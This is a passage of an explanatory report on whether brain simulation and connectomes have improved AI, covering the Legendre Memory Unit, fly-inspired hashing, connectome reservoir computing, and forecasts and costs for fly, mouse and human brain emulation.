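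An engineer could copy this pattern without copying the rest of the fly. But the physiologist Charles Sherrington described reciprocal innervation more than a century ago, so the connectome confirmed a principle that biologists already understood. The pattern also coordinates only the muscles within a leg. A walking fly has to coordinate six legs, and neither connectome did that in Muñoz Arias's simulations.

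## Has brain simulation improved AI systems?

Brain simulation has improved AI systems only slightly so far. The clearest contribution is the Legendre Memory Unit, a memory component for artificial neural networks developed by the laboratory that built Spaun. Other engineers have borrowed circuits or wiring from flies, worms and people, but simple artificial substitutes have usually worked about as well. By contrast, experiments on brains and animals have given AI some of its most important ideas, which engineers could use without simulating a brain.

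### Two ideas from experiments

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, while others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built both properties into an artificial network in 1980. The network applied each small pattern detector across the whole image, an operation called convolution, and then pooled nearby results so it could recognise a shape in different positions. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and later convolutional networks dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

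Convolutional networks have no spikes, cell types or connections measured in real brains. They also use identical connection strengths for the detectors at every position, which no real cortex does.

Reward-prediction learning grew out of experiments on how animals learn that a signal means food. Animals learn most when the outcome surprises them. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into an algorithm that learns from the error in its own predictions:

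δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the program's estimate of future reward from its current situation, r is the reward it gets next, V(s′) is its estimate from the situation that follows, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose a game-playing program's estimate for its position is 6, and it makes a move that brings no immediate reward but leads to a position with an estimate of 8. If γ is 1, the error is 2, so the program raises its estimate for the first position.

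Gerald Tesauro used this method to train a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s, before anyone had found it in the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal something very similar to δ.

### How the Legendre Memory Unit works

A network that processes speech or sensor readings needs a record of its recent input. Storing every reading takes a lot of memory, so the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU) stores a few numbers that describe the shape of the input over a window of length θ.

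Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith (2019), in *Legendre Memory Units*, started from the problem of delaying a signal by exactly θ seconds. A perfect delay needs infinite memory, because the signal could do anything in the meantime. They used a standard mathematical method, Padé approximation, to find the best imitation that d linked equations can provide:

θ · dm/dt = Am + Bu

Here u is the input and m is a list of d stored numbers. The fixed matrices A and B have these entries, with i and j running from 0 to d − 1:

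a_ij = −(2i + 1) if i < j, and (2i + 1)(−1)^(i−j+1) otherwise

b_i = (2i + 1)(−1)^i

If d is 1, this reduces to θ · dm/dt = −m + u, the same kind of leaky memory as the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron. If d is 2, the equations are:

θ · dm₀/dt = u − (m₀ + m₁)

θ · dm₁/dt = 3[(m₀ − m₁) − u]

The network can then estimate the input at any time θ′ within the window:

u(t − θ′) ≈ m₀ + m₁(2θ′/θ − 1)

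The first number, m₀, is the average level over the window, and m₁ describes the slope. Suppose a temperature has risen steadily over a 10-second window, from 10 degrees at the start to 20 now. The memory then holds m₀ = 15 and m₁ = −5. To find the temperature 3 seconds ago, the network calculates 15 − 5(0.6 − 1) = 17, which is correct.

The equations also update the memory. The estimate for the oldest moment is m₀ + m₁ = 10, so m₀ rises by (20 − 10)/10, or 1 degree a second. This is how fast the average should rise as new readings replace old ones in the window. The estimate for the present, m₀ − m₁, already equals the input, so the slope stays the same.

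Two numbers can't describe a temperature that rises and falls several times. Each additional number adds a curve with one more bend, from a family called the Legendre polynomials. The error is roughly proportional to θω/d, where ω is the highest frequency in the input, so an input that fluctuates twice as fast needs about twice as many numbers for the same accuracy.

In the full LMU, training determines what the network writes into this memory and what it calculates from the memory's contents, while the memory's own equations stay fixed.

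### What happened to the LMU

Voelker and colleagues tested the LMU on images of handwritten digits, presented one pixel at a time in a scrambled order. The LMU identified 97.15 percent correctly, compared with 89.86 percent for an LSTM and 95.38 percent for the best of the other networks tested. The LSTM is the most popular kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The LMU had about 102,000 trainable values, while most of the others had about 165,000. Its memory could also retain a slowly varying signal for 100,000 steps without any training.

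This is a real improvement that came from brain modelling. The LMU's memory began as a spiking network whose activity resembled that of "time cells", neurons found in several brain areas that fire at particular moments during a delay. But the designers derived the equations from the mathematics of delays rather than copying them from a brain circuit. The precise mathematics mattered, because the network performed worse when they changed the diagonal values of the memory matrix by as little as 0.001 and retrained it.

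A year later, Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues derived the same memory without starting from neurons. *HiPPO* (2020) treats it as one solution to the general problem of how best to summarise a signal's history with polynomials. Another solution from the same framework scored 98.3 percent on the scrambled digits. Gu and others later developed state-space models, which some language models now combine with more conventional layers. The LMU deserves a small share of the credit for this work, though engineers can understand and use it without knowing any neuroscience.

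In *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training*, Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2021) simplified the LMU so that a computer could process a whole sequence at once. Training became up to 220 times faster, and accuracy on the digits rose to 98.49 percent. A version for language was 93.20 percent accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive, compared with 92.82 percent for DistilBERT, a small language model with about twice as many trainable values.

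Researchers still use the LMU for specialised tasks, although it did not replace mainstream language models. *Legendre Memory Unit with A Multi-Slice Compensation Model* (2026) applies it to wind-speed forecasts, and *Parallel Delayed Memory Units for Enhanced Temporal Modeling* (2025) builds on it to analyse medical signals and animal sounds. *Algorithm-hardware co-design of neuromorphic networks with dual memory pathways* (2025) uses a similar memory in a design for brain-inspired chips, but treats it as one example of a generic component.

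### Searching like a fly

Comparing a new image with every stored image is slow, so a program that looks for similar images can first give each image a short code, or hash, so that similar images tend to get similar codes. The standard method multiplies the numbers that represent the image by several sets of random values and uses the results as the code.

In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha pointed out that flies do something similar with odours. A fly has about 50 olfactory glomeruli, small structures that each collect signals from one type of smell receptor. The glomeruli pass these signals to the Kenyon cells, about 2,000 on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell adds up the input from a handful of glomeruli, and inhibition then silences all but the most active few percent. The cells that remain active form the code for the odour. Similar odours produce similar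 totals, so mostly the same cells stay active.

Engineers had already used versions of these steps separately, as *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2018) points out, so the new idea from the fly was to combine them.

Senge (2026), in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, rebuilt the fly hashing method. In a search for similar handwritten digits, the fly method with four active cells scored 3.1 times as high as the standard method with four random projections, but it used about 98 times as much arithmetic. When both methods did the same amount of arithmetic, the standard one gave better results on all four datasets. Results were more mixed when the fly method was compared with a version of the standard method that keeps only one bit from each projection.

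The original fly method used random connections because nobody had a complete map of the real ones. Senge replaced them with the wiring from four connectomes and compared each with rewired versions that preserved each glomerulus's and Kenyon cell's number of connections. The real wiring performed worse by a median of 1.6 percent. In a separate test, giving every glomerulus the same number of connections improved the results by 3.9 to 6.4 percent on average, depending on the connectome. Uneven wiring may benefit real flies, for example by devoting more cells to food odours, but those benefits don't apply to a search program.

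Later versions have moved further from the fly's anatomy. In *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (2020), Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues replaced the random connections with ones learned from data and outperformed earlier published results. *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) extends the method to searches for whole sets of items.

### Connectomes as fixed networks

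Reservoir computing is a way to use a connectome with little training. As in the earlier test on an untrained model of mouse cortex, the engineer leaves the network's connections fixed and trains only the output, a weighted sum of the units' activity.

In *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, Morra (2022) used fly wiring to predict a chaotic signal. The fly wiring was more consistent than random wiring in all four sets of trials and more accurate in some. In *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction*, Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2025) predicted the path of an object moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. Their fly networks were less likely than random ones to fit the training data too closely and then fail on new data.

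The usual remedy for that problem is regularisation, which penalises large output weights. When Costi and colleagues applied it strongly, the networks with both the fly's connections and its connection strengths almost always had the highest error. Stronger regularisation alone may therefore provide much of the advantage of fly wiring. A network with the entire connectome had a lower error than any of these, below 2 percent, but it was about 70 times larger than the largest of them.

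In the most informative comparison, *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) used maps of human brain wiring from MRI scans, with 83 regions for adults and 90 for newborns, to predict the output of a complicated equation. Earlier studies had found that human wiring performs better than rewired versions. But rewiring also moves strong and weak connections to new places, and this accounted for 28 to 75 percent of the apparent advantage in 200 adults, depending on the method of rewiring.

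After the researchers corrected for this, the wiring of 524 newborns still scored an average of 2.28 standard deviations above one kind of rewired network. They then tried an artificial "small-world" network, in which most connections are local and a few are long shortcuts. It had as many units and connections as the newborn maps, and the same connection strengths. It did better than the newborn wiring by one measure and about equally well by another. When the researchers made the artificial network more random, its advantage over rewired versions fell from 3.18 standard deviations to 0.08. An engineer can therefore get this benefit from a network generated in a few lines of code. The benefit is also fragile, since the newborn wiring's lead over the simplest rewired networks mostly disappeared with slightly more regularisation.

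Biological wiring might still be useful when there is no time to tune a network. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, tested the worm's connectome with 96 combinations of settings and found that its performance was consistently among the steadiest. The altered versions that performed better tended to be less steady. Researchers can now run such experiments with conn2res, a standard toolbox that Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox*, but connectome reservoirs remain research tools.

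The best evidence in favour of copied wiring comes from a network whose internal connections were also trained. In the addition and language experiments described earlier, Cho and colleagues found that fly wiring clearly beat rewired versions. On the language task, the fly-wired network scored 61.59 percent, while a fully connected network with about the same number of trainable values scored 8.72 percent. But the fully connected network had only 5,058 units, compared with 166,700 in the fly-wired one, which may explain its low score. The tasks were also very small by the standards of modern AI, with a vocabulary of only 100 words in the language task.

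### FlyCNS and robots

*FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) uses a connectome to help a simulated four-legged robot walk with limited communication between its parts. Each leg has its own controller, and a central coordinator exchanges messages with all four. The robot learns by reinforcement how to move, what to put in the messages and when to send them.

The researchers derived two numbers from the connectome. They measured how varied the connections are between the fly's leg neurons and the pathways to and from its brain, and calculated from this that 55.4 percent of the robot's messages should go up to the coordinator and 44.6 percent down to the legs. Training includes a small penalty for departing from this split.

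The table shows how well the robot followed movement commands, where 1 is perfect. With unlimited communication it scored 0.934.

| Communication allowed | FlyCNS | Fixed message schedule | Ordinary learned messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.908 |
| 50% | 0.918 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| 25% | 0.882 | 0.547 | 0.436 |

FlyCNS worked much better than the alternatives when communication was scarce, but there is little reason to attribute the improvement to the fly. Zhang and colleagues report no version of FlyCNS without the two numbers, or with different ones. Under the tightest limit, the robot sent only 44 percent of its traffic up to the coordinator, which is the opposite balance from the fly's. The rest of the design or the training schedule may explain the improvement. All of these results come from simulation.

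*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) describes a more direct use of fly wiring, in a network that steers a robot using cameras and distance sensors. The network needed about a fifth to a third as much arithmetic as two standard vision networks and handled a total loss of vision especially well. The estimated energy savings were modest, and the researchers still need to repeat the training and test the system on real hardware. The comparison with standard vision networks also can't show whether the fly's particular wiring is responsible for these gains.

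### Does AI need more neuroscience?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large artificial neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data and from trial and error. They can write long programs and prove new theorems. Their developers have not reported copying the wiring of any brain.

Some researchers still expect neuroscience to provide what these systems lack. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour appears too soon after birth for the animal to have learned it, so the genome must specify useful wiring. The genome can't list every connection, because recording the destinations of 100 trillion synapses among 86 billion neurons would take about 450 terabytes, and the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. It must instead contain compact rules for building a brain, which engineers might also be able to use.

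In 2023 Zador and many colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for more research in "NeuroAI". They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match the skills of a real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. Progress in language and mathematics is weak evidence of whether a machine could pass such a test.

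The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, is trying to build AI from a theory of the cortex. Its system, Monty, has many similar modules, loosely based on columns of cortex. Each module learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them, and the modules then vote on what they have found. In tests published in 2025, Monty learned to recognise household objects from few examples and could learn new ones without forgetting the old. Many trained networks do both poorly. However, recognising objects is a narrow task, and Monty's abilities come from its designers' theory rather than a copied brain circuit.

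Other researchers think that computing power and training matter far more than biological detail. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The history of language models supports him. Chilkuri and Eliasmith explain that transformers, the networks behind most of today's chatbots, replaced earlier designs partly because they can process all the words in a training text at once. This suits modern chips and makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text. Brains have to process speech as it arrives, so a more faithful copy of the brain would have lacked this advantage.

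The results from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour this second view on wiring. The small-world network matched the newborn brain, and random connections matched the fly's smell circuit. But Bertamini and colleagues note that their result also fits Zador's argument, because a genome could easily specify a few general properties of a network. Both sides can therefore accept that engineers don't need to copy individual connections.

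They still disagree about whether neuroscience has more general principles to offer. The success of ordinary AI doesn't settle this, because nobody has spent nearly as much on a brain-inspired alternative as on a leading language model. The benefits may also lie in areas such as energy use, where brains are still far more efficient. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The fly's search method could be useful on chips where each active unit uses a lot of energy but arithmetic uses little, though Senge did not test it on such hardware.

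## What does the record imply for building a partly copied mind?

Today, an engineer building a partly copied mind could copy some of a fly's reflexes and simple commands, but would have to design or train almost everything else. Better data may change that, but it is hard to say how soon, because forecasts of progress in this field have mostly been too optimistic.

### Forecasts and what happened

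In July 2009, Henry Markram told a TED audience that he could simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses within ten years. According to Scientific American, he added that a hologram would then talk to the audience. Yong (2019) revisited the prediction in *The Atlantic* exactly ten years later, when nobody had come close to fulfilling it.

Markram had been far more cautious in 2006, when he said in Boston University's *Mind over matter* that Blue Brain "may not be completed in our lifetime". It is hard to see what the project could have learned in three years to justify such a large change.

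In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed milestones on the way to a human emulation, without giving them dates.

| Milestone | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory | The wiring of a nervous system, plus the electrical properties of its cells and synapses | Wiring only |
| Automated pipeline | Software that turns a tissue sample into a running model with little human help | Not reached, since people still correct the maps |
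| Organism simulation | A nervous system, body and surroundings, built from general data about a species | Partly reached in worms and flies |
| Partial emulation | A retina, insect ganglion or similar system copied from a scanned brain | Fly circuits come closest, but lack measured synaptic strengths |
| Worm emulation | A full copy of *C. elegans* or a similarly simple animal | Not reached |
| Invertebrate emulation | An insect or snail that can learn | Not reached |
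| Mammal emulation | A mouse or rat, then a larger mammal, then a human | Not reached |

Sandberg and Bostrom correctly suspected that modellers might succeed with a more complex invertebrate before the worm, and they named fruit flies as a promising choice.

They did give dates for computing power. They estimated that if hardware kept improving at its historical rate, a computer able to run a human brain as a spiking network could exist as early as 2019. Fudan University's model reached the right number of neurons in 2024, but Schons reports that it needed 14,000 GPUs, ran 120 times slower than a brain and had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron. So even the hardware forecast, which was probably the easiest to make, was somewhat optimistic.

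Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, has made the boldest recent forecast. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain with 70 million neurons within two years. The journalist Robert Hart called this timeline "to put it generously, ambitious".

Eon built its fly from a wiring map that other researchers had finished, and no such map exists for a mouse. Schons describes a US government programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Eon could run 70 million simple neurons with estimated wiring by its deadline, but the result would be more like the supercomputer simulations described earlier than a copy of a mouse.

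### What the 2025 report found

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and they found large advances in recording brain activity since 2008. Electrodes once recorded a few hundred neurons at a time and can now record several thousand. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and researchers have recorded about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish. But most of these optical methods are too slow to catch individual spikes, and recordings last only minutes or hours.

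Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Checking the software's tracing alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron, because mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the total cost to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

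That is more plausible than it was in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that having people check a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces the checking about 80-fold. If software can take over nearly all of the checking, Schons expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

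Another new method, expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can trace its neurons. Researchers can also stain the tissue to show which proteins it contains, and this could supply some of the chemistry that current maps lack.

Modelling has advanced too, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that a shortage of data holds it back. Researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the neural activity of the same animal, and nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure.

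Schons gives these estimates for a first convincing emulation:

| Brain | Cost | Date | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Three to eight years from 2026 | Not stated |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The mouse and human figures depend on success with a smaller brain first. They are for a generic member of the species, not a particular individual with its memories. The human figure also depends on prices continuing to fall, because scanning a whole human brain would cost about $100 billion at current prices, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the work dramatically, because much of it involves handling tissue, and chemistry and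 physics limit how fast that can be done.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish. This estimate isn't independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report.

These forecasts are more careful than Markram's, with stated conditions and wide margins of error. But the forecasters also hope to attract money. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), tells potential funders that they could have "outsized impact".

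### From a fly to a mouse

A mouse's brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, but copying it would be more than 500 times harder in some respects and less than 500 times harder in others. The table uses figures from Schons and the 2025 report. The fly's image data and recording rate, and both amounts of checking, are calculated from those figures.

| Requirement | Fly | Mouse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
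| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 500 |
| Image data for the wiring map | About 100 terabytes | About 1 million terabytes | 10,000 |
| Checking the map by hand | 29 person-years | 1.4 million person-years | 48,000 |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron | 28 million | 14 billion | 500 |
| Hardware for a simple model | A gaming computer | About 20 GPUs | – |

The image data grows with the brain's volume, which is 10,000 times larger in a mouse than in a fly. The checking grows even faster. A fly neuron takes about 25 minutes to check and a mouse neuron at least 40 hours, which is 96 times as long. A mouse also has 500 times as many neurons, so checking its whole brain would take at least 48,000 times as much work. Even an 80-fold reduction would leave 17,500 person-years. Schons's estimate of a few hundred million dollars therefore depends on automating the checking almost completely.

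Recording is probably the hardest part. Schons assumes that capturing a neuron's activity well takes 200 measurements a second. The best optical methods follow a million neurons at about 20 measurements a second each, or 20 million measurements a second in total. That total is close to what a fly would need, though nobody has achieved it in a fly. A mouse would need 700 times more.

According to the report's summary, data collection has improved about fivefold per decade. At that pace, a 700-fold improvement would take about 40 years. Emulating a mouse in the 2030s would therefore require inferring most neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do.

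### How much does past failure prove?

Modellers have had 20 years and more than half a billion euros, and no copied circuit has produced a mind. This is weaker evidence against the hybrid path than it seems.

There have been very few large attempts. If each had a one in five chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The actual attempts weren't independent, since Markram led both Blue Brain and the early Human Brain Project.

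The need for funding also shaped the promises. Noah Hutton, who spent years filming Blue Brain, wrote in Scientific American that about three years in, the project had magnificent visualisations of rat cortex but was making little progress towards a human brain. Talk then turned to a larger project that would bring enough money. When a project's leaders set a target to win a grant, missing it is stronger evidence that the target was unrealistic than that the method doesn't work.

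Blue Brain's defenders point out that brain simulations often weren't meant to produce AI. Markram told Yong that he had never intended the simulation to do much of anything, though he told the TED audience something different.

Finally, the best maps are new, and almost all the evidence from complete fly connectomes dates from 2024 or later.

The failures are still good evidence that when a simulated mouse or human brain is forecast to be a few years away, it will probably take much longer. The recent experiments with rewired controls are much better evidence about the hybrid path than the older projects are, because they tested whether copied structure helps.

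### If data is the bottleneck

Many people who work on emulation think earlier models failed because they had too little data. On this view, we can learn little from the record about what a well-measured copy could do. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* similarly describes a scale that rates a copy by the quality and completeness of the measurements behind it rather than by its number of neurons.

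Schons gives the worm as an example. Models of it may have failed for lack of data, even though its nervous system is small and critics treat it as the easy case. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that current tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm and less than a third in one that moves freely.

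The fly results give this view some support, because better maps soon led to correct predictions about feeding and walking circuits. A project on larval zebrafish could provide a stronger test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain to map its wiring. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the map to be ready in 2026.

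It is hard to know which data to collect. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central, unresolved question, and Schons concedes that an accurate model might need hundreds of kinds of molecular label. If every failure can be blamed on a missing measurement, no experiment could count against the idea. Its supporters should therefore say in advance what a model built from a given dataset should be able to do. For example, they could predict that a fly model with measured synaptic strengths and gap junctions will coordinate its six legs without a ready-made controller.

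### If understanding is the bottleneck

Others think the main problem is that nobody understands brains well enough to copy them usefully. The computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that the case for large simulations is circular, because they are supposed to help researchers test ideas about the brain, but researchers would need very advanced ideas to build them. "Once neuroscience is 'finished,' we should be able to do it," Lindsay said.

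Much in the record supports this. Spaun's designers knew how each task could work, and a hand-written rule steered the simulated fly that navigated by smell. More data would still need interpreting, because the same wiring can produce different behaviour.

The disagreement matters to funders. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that extra money can easily buy more microscopes and computers but does much less to speed up understanding.

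Still, copying a circuit can work without a full understanding of it. In the fly's feeding and walking circuits, the wiring led modellers to neurons and effects they had not known about. They needed to know what went into the network and what should come out, such as which neurons detect sugar and which ones move the mouthparts, but they needed to know much less about how the neurons in between worked.

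### Copying reflexes and engineering coordination

The fly experiments suggest a more modest version of the hybrid path. The copied wiring produced reflexes and simple choices, while added controllers and rules handled steering and coordination. An engineer could divide a machine the same way, using a copied circuit to decide what it should do and ordinary engineering to carry out the decision.

Copying a reflex circuit would work with today's maps, but it might not be very useful, because reflexes are usually easy to program. For example, a few lines of code can make a robot extend a feeding tube when it detects sugar. A copied circuit would be more useful where many signals compete and nobody knows how to weigh them. No experiment has yet shown that it would do better in such cases than a network trained for the purpose.

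The line between the copied and engineered parts may also move if better brain maps and body models let a simulated fly coordinate its own legs. But if the line stays roughly where it is, the result would hardly be a copied mind, because planning, language and most learning would come from the engineered part. The copied part would supply something closer to instincts.

### What a partial copy would need

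The builders would first need a part of the brain that can work separately from the rest. A patch of cortex is a poor candidate because, as the Blue Brain team found, most of its input comes from elsewhere in the brain. An animal's retina is better because its main input is light and its output leaves through a single nerve.

They would also need to know what the part's inputs and outputs mean. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that cortical columns and the hippocampus would be hard to emulate for this reason, even though many scientists study them. They recommended starting with the retina, then the relay in the thalamus and then visual cortex, so that each model could receive realistic signals from the one before it.

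Finally, the copy would have to outperform an ordinary network trained to take its place. For a fair comparison, the network would need the same inputs, training data and number of adjustable values as the copy.

These requirements conflict, because the better an engineer knows a circuit's inputs and outputs, the easier it is to train an ordinary network to imitate it. For example, a network trained on recordings of a circuit's responses to 10,000 images could learn to reproduce those responses without any of the circuit's wiring. A copy of the circuit would be worth building only if it could do something that a network couldn't learn from the recordings, such as responding correctly to very different images, learning a new task from fewer examples or using less energy. So far, there is little evidence of such advantages in AI.

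### Training on recordings instead

Much of the new money is going to projects that don't copy wiring. In November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which will train an AI model to predict activity across the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

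The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned sets of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner, which locates it to within about a millimetre. In separate sessions, they use magnetic sensors to track the activity from one millisecond to the next.

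The team hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either method can measure, an idea it calls the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis". There is good reason to doubt this, because a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons and a scanner measures only their combined effect on blood oxygen. Even with four neurons, an average of 5 spikes a second could mean that each fires 5 times or that one fires 20 times and the others don't fire. Millisecond timing and behaviour would rule out some possibilities, but probably not enough to identify what individual neurons are doing.

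The mouse model trained on MICrONS recordings did not have this problem because its data came from individual neurons. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that digital twins of at least parts of the human brain should eventually be possible.

Other organisations are making similar bets. Meta released a model that predicts people's brain responses to sights and sounds (*Introducing TRIBE v2*, 2026). The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that such models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. It calls the outcome "far from settled". In the article, Bing Wen Brunton, who led the experiment with a worm's connectome in a fly's body, and Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether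 an explanation has to include the body.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* adds that people may never be able to extract simple principles from these models because they have so many parameters, and that most results so far cover a narrow range of behaviour.

The hybrid path doesn't require an explanation, so an engineer might not mind the lack of one. But a model that predicts a brain's activity doesn't necessarily have that brain's abilities. It could predict how someone's brain responds to a chess position without being able to choose a good move.

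Stanford's stated aims are to advance neuroscience and eventually help patients. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reports that the goal is faster detection and treatment of brain disorders. The project could still provide a useful test for AI. Stanford plans to release the data, so other researchers could train two identical networks on the same scenes and tasks and give only one the brain recordings. If that network learned faster or handled new tasks better, engineers could benefit from brain data without copying any of the brain's wiring.
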